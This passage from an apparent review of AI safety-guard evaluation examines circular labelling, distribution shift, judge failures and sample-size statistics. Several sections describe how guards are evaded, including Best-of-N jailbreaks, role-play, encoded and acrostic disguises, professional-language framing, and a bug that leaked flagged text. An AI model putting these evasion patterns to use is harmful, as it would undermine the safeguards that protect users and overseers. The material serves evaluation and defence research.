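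Much of WildGuard's lead probably came from data that GPT-4 hadn't labelled. The largest gap is on Aegis, and WildGuard's training data included the human-written prompts behind Aegis's training set. Without Aegis, the average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6. When Rao and colleagues left all the older human-written data out of training, WildGuard's average fell to 84.8, level with GPT-4. When they instead left out the 1,888 messages from real users, it fell to 83.9. If the two losses are additive, a WildGuard trained on GPT-4's labels alone would have averaged about 82.6, two points below GPT-4.

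When WildGuard was trained without the real users' messages, almost all of the loss was on ToxicChat, where its F1 fell by 10.3 points. That would put it at about 60.5, well behind GPT-4. The Moderation API had labelled those messages, and its F1 on ToxicChat is only 25.4, so WildGuard is very unlikely to have gained by copying an accurate labeller. Distribution shift is the best explanation for the loss. Relabelling the same 1,888 messages with GPT-4 and retraining WildGuard would test this. If its ToxicChat score stayed near 71, that would suggest the text matters more than the source of its labels.

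The results on responses fit the same explanation. GPT-4 supplied all of WildGuard's training labels for harmful responses and refusals, and WildGuard came close to GPT-4 on those tasks but didn't clearly beat it. WildGuard scored higher on two of four public response benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, it trailed GPT-4 by 1.9 points on response harm and 3.8 on refusals, although GPT-4 helped check that test, which may have widened the gap.

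### In what sense the teacher is a ceiling

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts, which provided nearly all the training labels for six small student models. They trained the students to reproduce these labels, then tested them and Llama Guard, the teacher, on 6,361 other prompts, 600 of them harmless. The test labels came from the categories that existing benchmarks had given their prompts, without input from the teacher.

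| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The students kept most of the teacher's skill when tested on labels it hadn't supplied, which would be very unlikely if they had learned only its quirks. The evidence that they improved on the teacher is weak. The Qwen2.5 student raised 23 false alarms to the teacher's 29, a difference that could easily be chance, and missed 163 more harmful prompts than the teacher did. The DistilBERT student caught more harmful prompts than the teacher but raised twice as many false alarms. Slightly raising or lowering the teacher's threshold might have produced much the same results. The students may also have had an advantage on the harmless prompts, which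 came from the same collections as their training data.

The study's main scores are for a harder task, naming the type of harm. They use macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for seven harm categories. On the main set of 1,176 undisguised prompts, the teacher scored 0.556 and the Qwen2.5 student 0.503. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose this teacher because it had the best macro-F1 of the candidates on the same benchmark, which slightly favours it in the comparison. But it scored only 0.517 at that stage, so many of the categories it gave the students must have been wrong.

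Da Cruz Filho and colleagues write that "the teacher is a ceiling", because its blind spots pass to every student. They found two such blind spots. The teacher often missed personal information in a dataset made up entirely of it, and it labeled some prompts safe in two collections that contain only harmful ones. The origin of the data showed that these labels were wrong, so the researchers corrected them, but there is no comparable way to find mistakes in a mixed collection.

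The ceiling applies to mistakes the teacher makes consistently. Suppose the teacher gets 10% of items wrong, 4% because it misunderstands one kind of harm and 6% through random slips. A student that learned the teacher's rule, including the misunderstanding, but none of the slips would get only 4% wrong and so be more accurate than the teacher.

One result in the study may be a blind spot of this kind. Harmful advice was the weakest category for models of every size. On the full benchmark, the teacher and a student with 4 million parameters each caught about 14% of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, since a failure at every size is unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. But every student learned from this teacher, so they would all have failed if the teacher had overlooked harmful advice. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 also did poorly, but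 it belongs to the same family as the teacher. One test would be to train a student on human labels for this category. If it still failed, the definition would be the more likely cause.

Nobody has checked how well the converted test labels match human judgement. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that a systematic error in the conversion would affect all the models alike and leave their ranking unchanged. That holds only if every model makes the same error as the conversion equally often.

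### A sharp fall on new prompts

The best-known evidence that guards transfer poorly to new prompts is from November 2025. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

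Young wrote the new prompts, intending 135 to be harmful and 10 to be harmless. Most of the harmful ones present a request as ordinary business, research or security work. Expert annotators labelled the prompts, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.89. Because so few prompts were harmless, this means they disagreed on about two of the 145. Young doesn't name the experts or state whether they knew which label was intended.

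The two sets also have very different shares of harmless prompts, about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one. This lowers the accuracy of a lenient guard on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts at the same rate. The last column of the table removes this effect. It gives estimates based on each guard's accuracy on harmful prompts overall, and the ranges allow for anywhere from none to all of the 10 new harmless prompts being judged correctly. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total. The guards' reported accuracies fit the stated total, which the estimates use.)

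| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% → 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
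| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did worse at detecting harm in the new prompts, catching about a third of the harmful ones compared with nine-tenths in the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall comes mostly from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for generalising best, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of all the harmless ones. Flagging half of all prompts at random would give equally stable results. Granite Guardian also replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict in 11% of cases.

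Young suspects contamination or overfitting to public benchmarks, but concedes that the data can't prove it. This is plausible for the three guards with the best public scores, since many of the public prompts are jailbreaks that had circulated since 2022 and 2023. Distribution shift is at least as good an explanation, because the new prompts differ so much in style from the public ones. Young also admits possibly favouring attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

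Some of the misses may reflect the guards' policies. A few of Young's published examples are questions that an honest employee could ask, and a guard whose policy gives users the benefit of the doubt should pass them. It is also unclear how Young counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, because the software that read the guards' answers looked for verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe". If many of the new prompts got that label and it didn't count as unsafe, Qwen3Guard's strict mode would have done better.

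Qwen's models didn't label the public prompts, so circular test labels can't explain the high scores on them. Some of the misses could still be inherited from the Qwen models that labelled the training data, if those models also tend to pass harmful requests in professional language. Running those models on the 145 prompts would show whether they miss the same ones.

Two more sets of prompts would help separate contamination from distribution shift. One would contain newly written requests as blunt as the public ones, and the other would restate the public requests in business language. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do badly on the new blunt requests. A guard whose errors came only from the change in style would catch those but miss the restated ones. People who know each guard's policy could relabel the 145 prompts to measure the effect of policy.

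### Replies that had already fooled one judge

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues report that safety judges do little better than chance on replies to jailbreaks. They ran five attack methods on four chat models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

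They used these ratings to test four judges: an Aegis guard, Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier and JailJudge. On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, the judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). HarmBench's classifier, which had agreed with people 93% of the time in its developers' validation, was right on only 45% of the replies that one chat model gave to undisguised requests.

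Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the replies. To save effort, they had people rate only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged every reply in the test that people rated as harmless.

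Suppose a second judge catches 80% of harmful replies and normally passes 95% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent of StrongREJECT's, it would score 87.5% on a balanced test made this way. If it passed only 30% of the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had misjudged as harmful, it would score 55%, close to the actual result. A judge can therefore score near chance on this test and still be accurate on ordinary replies. The near-chance result also suggests that the judges make many of the same mistakes.

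*A Coin Flip for Safety* supports that with a further test, which measured one judge's accuracy on replies that the other three had all got wrong. Accuracy fell as low as 17%, but it would have stayed near its usual level if the judges' errors were independent. Wrong human labels may explain some of the overlap, but hardly all of it if the hired labellers' error rate was near the 5% found in the review.

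These shared errors matter most where an attacker makes many attempts. A method called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge marks any reply as harmful. The more replies it generates, the more likely it is to find one that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also found harmful.

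The researchers attribute the judges' failures to distribution shift, since attacks produce garbled and unusual text. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) found a related pattern in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study of 26 small chat models. Automatic judges were more likely to call a reply ambiguous if it was long or not fluent. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show how often the judges' verdicts were wrong.

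A difference in policy probably explains less here. The raters looked at whether the model was willing to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, and a judge might use another standard. But the most common human rating was 1, the least harmful, so many of StrongREJECT's false alarms were not close calls. Circularity can't explain the low accuracy, because people supplied the reference labels. To measure how much of the low accuracy comes from how the replies were selected, people would have to rate a random sample of all the replies, including those StrongREJECT had passed. If the judges did well on that sample, the near-chance results would be mainly due to the choice of hard cases.

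### Disguised requests in Chinese

Guards also missed many unsafe replies in C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark from September 2026. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), four large chat models answered 538 risky queries and 8,877 disguised versions of them. The disguises include role play, encoded text and messages hidden in the first characters of successive lines. The table shows how seven guards judged the replies to the disguised queries.

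| Guard | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NemoGuard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

About 20% of these replies were unsafe, so a guard that passed every reply would have been about 80% accurate. The guards were between 80% and 84% accurate, except for PolyGuard, which flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones.

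Models assigned most of the reference labels, but none of these models was among the guards tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each judged every reply, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the replies they disagreed on. Three experts then did blind checks on 20% of the replies with unanimous verdicts, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those on which all three models differed. All three could differ because "disputed" was also a label. Four-fifths of the unanimous labels therefore had no human check, and Yang and colleagues warn that errors shared by the labelling models could remain.

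The results don't suggest that links to the labelling models helped guards much. WildGuard, trained mainly on labels from an earlier OpenAI model, caught the fewest unsafe replies. The top two guards come from Alibaba. About 27% of Qwen3Guard's training data is Chinese, whereas WildGuard's is English. Familiarity with the test language seems to have mattered far more than links to the labelling models.

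The disguises are another kind of distribution shift. The two methods that hide a message in the first characters of lines account for 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe replies, or 24%. No guard caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies from one method or 26% from the other. From these figures, we can infer that YuFeng-XGuard caught between 77% and 84% of the other unsafe replies, compared with 63.5% overall. WildGuard caught only 24% to 30% of them, so most of its misses were replies without these hidden messages.

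Policy differences explain some of the rest. Yang and colleagues used an internal Chinese policy under which a faithful translation is unsafe if the original text is. In their example, a chat model translated a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses warnings about it. The reference label is "unsafe", but YuFeng-XGuard passed the translation, which many companies' policies would also allow.

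The chat models gave only 39 unsafe replies to the plain queries, too few to show how well the guards would have done without the disguises. A fairer comparison would test the guards on replies with the same harmful content in plain and disguised form. If the guards caught the plain versions and missed the disguised ones, distribution shift would be the cause. If they missed both, the cause would more likely be a difference in policy or a blind spot from training, which outsiders can't easily tell apart because the full policy isn't public.

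### A model rater with a broader rule

In May 2026 a Google team reported an even larger gap between guards and reference labels, but a model produced those labels. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated test queries about self-harm from a detailed list of topics and documented cases. Four chat models answered the queries, and a large language model rated each answer as harmful, risky or safe. Depending on the chat model, it rated 9.9% to 25.5% of the answers as harmful or risky, averaging 16.5%. Three guards flagged 0.56%, 1.44% and 4.21% of the answers.

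Rashid and colleagues consider this a critical deficiency in the guards, arguing that the rater reasons better and that people had checked it. Reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 ratings (8.6%) across this test and another on medical advice. Even if the self-harm ratings had that same error rate and every error was a false alarm, about 8% of the replies would still be harmful or risky, nearly twice the share the strictest guard flagged. The rater's mistakes alone therefore probably don't explain the gap.

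A difference in policy is the more likely explanation. The rater's "risky" category includes replies that discuss self-harm without giving details of where to get help. A guard that checks for encouragement or instructions would pass many of those replies, and its developers might not count that as a mistake. Rashid and colleagues left medical advice out of the comparison because the guards had no matching category, but for self-harm they treated "harmful or risky" as equivalent to the guards' "unsafe".

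Distribution shift may also contribute, since the queries are indirect and the guards may be better at spotting explicit language. The guards appear under code names, so readers can't check whether any are related to the rater. A simple first step would be to report the guards' results on harmful and risky replies separately. If the guards caught most of the harmful replies and passed the risky ones, the gap would reflect a difference in policy. If they also missed the harmful ones, people who hadn't seen the rater's verdicts would need to label a sample of those replies to establish whether the guards or the rater was wrong.

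## What evidence would separate accuracy from agreement

Most new tests change the text, the policy and the labeller at the same time, so published comparisons can't show why guards score lower on new labels. An experiment that changed only the labeller would be the most direct test of circularity.

### A crossed experiment

Two labelling models from different developers, A and B, and a group of people would each label the same prompts under one written policy. Researchers would then fine-tune the same base model three times, once on each set of labels, and test all three guards on new prompts labelled by A, B and a second group of people. The preference leakage experiments crossed teachers and judges in much the same way, but for chat models' written answers.

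The table shows invented results, as percentages of test labels that each guard matched.

| Guard trained on labels from | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels | Tested on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **94** | 89 | 84 |
| Model B | 89 | **92** | 83 |
| People | 86 | 85 | **88** |

The guards behind these figures are almost equally good, with true accuracies of 90%, 89% and 90%, yet each scores highest on labels from its own source. A's student is 8 points ahead of the guard trained by people on A's labels and 4 points behind it on people's labels.

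Circularity can be defined as the average of the three matching cells minus the average of the other six, or 91.3 − 86.0 = 5.3 points. A better guard scores higher across its whole row, and labels that are easier to agree with raise scores down a whole column. Each row and column has one matching cell and two others, so these effects cancel in the subtraction. In the accuracy formula, 1 − g − e + 2c, the guard's error rate g and the labels' error rate e both drop out. This leaves twice the difference in the shared error rate c between matching and non-matching cells, which can be calculated without knowing which labels are correct.

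The same calculation works for two sources at a time. For A and people, the excess is half of 94 + 88 − 84 − 86, or 6 points. For A and B it is 4 points, because in this example the two models make some of the same mistakes. A cheaper experiment without human labels would therefore underestimate the excess, and would measure it as zero if A and B made identical mistakes.

With two possible verdicts, the two-source excess depends only on prompts where the two sources disagree and the two guards also disagree. On each of these prompts, either both guards match their own source or both match the other's. If the first case makes up 8% of all test prompts and the second makes up 2%, the excess is 6 points. With 2,000 test prompts, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same labels can produce slightly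 different guards.

An excess close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would refute the charge of circularity for those labellers and that policy. For example, if the guard trained on people's labels beat A's student by 2 points on all three sets of test labels, A's labels would be as fair a test of the guards as people's labels. If there were a clear excess but A's student still beat the other guard on people's labels, A would be a good source of training labels but a poor source of test labels.

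The experiment can't detect a mistake that all three sources make and all three guards learn, because it raises every cell equally. The base model could also distort the result if it came from the same family as A. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an evaluation with the same difficulty. It was run entirely on one model family, and the paper concedes that this design can't separate the flaws of model judges in general from those of that family. Repeating the crossed experiment with a second base model would help to separate the two.

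The main expense is the human training labels. Three people who each spent a minute on each of 10,000 prompts would need 500 hours.

### Independent human labels

It is much cheaper to test finished guards against independent human labels, from people who saw no model's verdict and did not work on the guard. Such a test measures accuracy under a given policy, but it can't show how much of a guard's score on another benchmark comes from its training labels. The raters need a policy that nobody changes after seeing the results, and they shouldn't know which guards are being compared.

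The prompts should come from real users. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, prove that a low error rate on generated data can't by itself guarantee a low one on real data. They also deliberately built a worst-case image classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated images but 99.25% of real ones. Among ordinarily trained classifiers, those that did better on generated images tended to do better on real ones too. A synthetic test is therefore some evidence about real use, but a developer can't tell how strong that evidence is without testing on real prompts.

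Estimating a proportion p to within a margin m at 95% confidence requires a random sample of about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² labeled items. For a guard that is 90% accurate and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864.

| Aim | Assumption | Random prompts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard's accuracy, ±2 points | 90% accurate | 864 | 864 |
| One guard's accuracy, ±1 point | 90% accurate | 3,457 | 3,457 |
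| A 2-point gap between two guards, tested on the same prompts | Verdicts differ on 10% of prompts | 1,960 | About 196 |
| The same gap, with separate prompts for each guard | 90% and 88% accurate | 3,840 for each | 7,680 |
| One guard's recall, ±2 points | 80% recall, 7% of prompts unsafe | 22,000 | Up to 22,000 |

The third row uses a different formula because detecting a gap reliably takes more data than estimating one score. If two guards give different verdicts on a share d of prompts and their accuracies differ by Δ, the sample needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / Δ² prompts. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With d at 10% and Δ at 2 percentage points, that is about 1,960 prompts.

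People would need to label only the prompts on which the two guards disagree, about 196 of the 1,960. When the guards agree on a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so it doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If one guard is right on 118 of the 196 and the other on the remaining 78, the first is about 2 percentage points more accurate over all 1,960. Unlike reviewing only one guard's failures, this method treats both guards the same way. It doesn't measure how accurate either guard is, because people never see the mistakes that both make.

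Recall takes many more labeled prompts to measure precisely than accuracy does. In ToxicChat's trial batch, 7% of real prompts were toxic. At that rate, a random sample of 864 would contain only about 60 unsafe prompts, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A developer could therefore publish a precise accuracy figure while knowing little about how many harmful prompts the guard misses.

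Developers can get by with fewer human labels if they sample more heavily where the guard and an existing model label conflict, as long as they also sample the other prompts and weight the results by each group's share of the prompts. Suppose the two conflict on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts. People label 400 of the conflicts and find the guard right on half. They label 600 of the other prompts and find it right on 97%. The guard's estimated accuracy is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 97%, or 92.3%. Without the weights, the same labels would give 78.2%. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for 1,000 prompts drawn at random.

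If human raters err on 10% of prompts, independently of the guards, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.6 points, and the comparison needs about 3,070 prompts instead of 1,960. Using the majority label from three raters removes many random mistakes, but not the ones that most raters make.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Human labels are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to supplement them with model labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method, which uses a small human-labelled sample to measure how far the model's labels distort a result and then subtracts the distortion.

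Suppose a developer has 20,000 prompts labelled by a model and another 500 labelled by both the model and people, all sampled at random from the same traffic.

1. Score the guard against the model's labels on the 20,000 prompts. It matches 95.0%.
2. Score it twice on the other 500. It matches 95.2% of the model's labels and 90.0% of people's.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference of 5.2 points, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how much the model's labels inflate the score.
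4. Take the rectifier away from the large-sample score. The corrected accuracy is 95.0 − 5.2, or 89.8%.

In symbols, let f be 1 when the guard matches the model's label and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the human label. With N prompts in the large sample and n in the small one, the estimate is

(average of f over the N prompts) − (average of f − Y over the n prompts)

and its 95% margin is 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

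The estimate is right on average however bad the model's labels are, because the small human-labelled sample is used to measure and correct their bias. But the model must not have learned from the human labels used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that predictions must be independent of the data used for inference. A developer who chose the labelling prompt by its agreement with the 500 human labels would need a fresh sample, or the correction would probably be too small.

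Adding the 20,000 model labels can make the estimate slightly less precise. If the model and people disagree on 50 of the 500 prompts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, compared with 2.6 points from the 500 human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. In this example the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points. At that weight, the 20,000 model labels reduce the margin about as much as 50 more human labels would.

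Choosing the weight from the same small sample adds some error. Mani, Xu and colleagues show in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the model and human labels are correlated strongly enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), or 0.1 with 102 human labels.

Treating the model's labels as correct would give an estimate of 95.0% with a margin of error of 0.3 points, but that estimate is about 5 points too high. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the same mistake in planning a study makes researchers collect too little data.

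### Why the saving is at most half

The small gain in this example reflects a general limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited model labels.

The saving in human labels depends on the correlation, ρ, between two scores for each item: whether the guard is right according to people, and whether it is right according to the judge. At best, adding the judge's labels multiplies the effective size of the human sample by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the guard, so the multiplier can't exceed 2. If the judge and the guard are wrong equally often, a disagreement between them is as likely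 to be the judge's mistake as the guard's, so people still have to decide which is wrong.

Circularity reduces the saving further. In the table, the guard and the labelling model are both 90% accurate, and only the overlap between their errors changes. The last column applies the multiplier to 500 human labels.

| Prompts on which both are wrong | Guard's score on the model's labels | Best possible value of 500 human labels |
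|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 900 |
| 1% (independent errors) | 82.0% | 820 |
| 5% | 90.0% | 623 |
| 7.6% (the example above) | 95.2% | 549 |
| 10% (a perfect copy) | 100% | 500 |

A guard that perfectly copies the labelling model matches all its labels, so a developer can't use those labels to find the guard's errors. The labels therefore help least with the guards that most need correcting. The developer would do better to use labels from a model whose errors overlap less with the guard's.

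Dorner and colleagues also found limited savings in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer helped a little, and in one case raised the multiplier slightly above 2 when the judge was about 5% more accurate than the model it judged.

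The limit is looser for a judge that is more accurate than the guard. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could multiply the value of human labels by up to 4. This may often apply, because many guards are small and many labelling models are large, but it wouldn't have applied to WildGuard and GPT-4, which scored about the same on public prompt sets. The theorem also assumes uniform random sampling, and targeted samples can do somewhat better. The theorem covers crowd workers as well as models, so cheap human labels have the same limited value if the workers are no more accurate than the guard.

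The same paper shows how skipping the correction can mislead developers. Suppose several guards are better than the labelling model in the strict sense that each is right wherever the model is right. All of a guard's errors are then shared with the labels, so c equals g and the accuracy formula becomes 1 − e + g. The guard with the most errors gets the highest score, and the ranking is reversed. Real guards won't fit this pattern exactly, but on MMLU, labels from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

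### How "you" misled the toxicity labellers

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) shows how a small human sample can expose an error that several models share. The study compared model labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

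Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so the error changed the study's conclusion. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points in the crowd's. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a 5% sample of the comments, about two-thirds of the distortion disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion.

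All seven language models tested over-flagged "you". They came from six developers, including Google, Meta and Alibaba, so a jury of models from different developers could easily have made the same mistake. A crossed experiment with two of these models and no people might also have missed it.

Overall agreement would not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The result depends on whether the labeller's errors are concentrated in one part of the data. For a guard, the equivalent check would compare false alarms across topics, languages or styles of request.

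*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another remedy: build the judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the calculation, and allow those rates to differ between parts of the data. The toxicity study shows why the rates must be allowed to differ. When Yue and Vance applied the textbook correction, which uses one pair of rates for the whole collection, Haiku's false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

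A targeted human sample worked better. The method uses the model's scores to choose comments that strongly affect the result and are hard to predict. People label these comments, and the method weights each label by the comment's known chance of selection. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise, but 250 were not. Even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change. For this kind of question, the method's intervals were typically 0.63 times as wide as those from PPI++, which samples uniformly.

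The reference labels were still majority votes by crowd workers, usually four per comment. Yue and Vance considered whether the models had noticed real hostility that the crowd missed, but raters who could see the preceding comment reported no rise in hostility either. The finding may not apply directly to chatbot guards, because the word "you" did not raise Haiku's false-alarm rate in a set of conversations between people and chatbots.

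### Outcomes that don't depend on labels

All these tests compare verdicts with labels. Another approach is to set attackers a goal in advance and see whether they reach it. In Anthropic's trial of Constitutional Classifiers, participants could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When they required about as much detail as the unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six answered.

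This is better evidence of protection than a high F1, because a guard can't pass by agreeing with its teacher. The trial also tested the surrounding software and exposed an implementation error that a benchmark of stored prompts would not have found. One report that looked like a complete success depended on this error, which let participants receive a short stretch of text after the guard had flagged it.

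Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. The roughly 183 active participants weren't a random sample of attackers. If they had been, zero successes would mean, at 95% confidence, that at most 1.6% of such attackers could succeed in similar conditions. One success by a more skilled group might also be enough to cause harm. The result covers only a narrow field of dangerous information, and models were still part of the process because they graded the answers.

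In automated tests, the later version of Anthropic's system refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the guards, and needed 23.7% more computation. Testing on attacks provides little information about false alarms, so Anthropic also measured refusals on real traffic. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, so the refusal rate can't be read as an error rate.

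Appeals from blocked users could help to separate accuracy from agreement. Suppose a guard blocks 1,000 requests, 60 users appeal, and reviewers decide that 45 of them were right. The guard made at least 45 mistakes, but we can't tell from the appeals how many of the other 940 blocks were wrong, since many people with a harmless question will just rephrase it or leave. A blind review of a random sample of all blocked requests, mixed with some that the guard had passed, would give a proper estimate of how many blocks were wrong.

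If an investigation traces real harm to a reply that the guard allowed, the guard clearly made a mistake, however the reply was labeled. But serious incidents are rare and people may never connect them with a chatbot, so a month without one is weak evidence that the guard works. A random check of passed requests is more sensitive, but even if reviewers find nothing harmful in 3,000 of them, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful requests per million passed.

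A developer with two candidate guards could assign users to them at random and compare successful appeals, incidents and the results of blind reviews. Both guards would face the same mix of requests, and neither would score better for resembling a labelling model. Reviewers would still need a policy to decide which appeals to accept, and privacy would limit what they could read. The developer should also red-team both guards on the most dangerous requests before exposing the public to a guard that might fail.

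### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can rarely run such trials, but they could learn more from existing benchmarks if developers recorded the origin of each item. Developers should record who or what wrote the prompt and the response, which model and version assigned the label, and which policy applied. They should also record whether a person checked the label and, if so, whether that person had seen a model's verdict first. Anyone could then score a guard separately on items labelled by people, by its teacher model and by unrelated models.

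*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* states that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model's labels, because human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39.

Yang and colleagues release every reply in their Chinese benchmark, along with its reference label and the original verdicts of all seven guards. They keep the full policy and the labelling models' prompts private. The fields they list for each record don't include whether an expert checked the label. Adding that field would let others recompute the guards' scores on the expert-checked replies alone.

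Developers should also use one model to make reference labels and a different one to validate them, and name both. Even models from different developers can make the same error, as they did in the toxicity study, so this doesn't replace a blind human sample.

Even correct labels make a poor test if they can be predicted from something irrelevant. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) proposes a "Benchmark Card" with seven measurements to detect this and related problems, and applies it to six benchmarks in which a model sees an image and a request and must decide whether the situation is safe. Some of the measurements test how well the labels can be predicted without the image's content, from the file's properties or the request alone. Others check, for example, how results change when unsafe cases become rare and whether there is a corrected subset without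 the known shortcuts.

On the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, a rule that labeled an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better, at 88.4%. The safe images came from a standard photograph collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the two sources tended to differ in image size. Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of safe and unsafe images with matching sizes. On these pairs, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, so Claude at least was not relying on size.

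On the other five benchmarks, the best rule based on image size reached only 58.2%. Some had other shortcuts. On HoliSafe, the best text-only score ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 91% of the time. Relying on the text is legitimate if the request itself is dangerous, but it means that a high score isn't evidence of understanding the image.

The card doesn't cover text guards, but developers could easily adapt the idea by trying to predict the labels from a prompt's length, punctuation or source dataset. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, every safe item came from one source, so a rule that labeled everything from the other sources unsafe would get all 11,810 of those items right without using their text.
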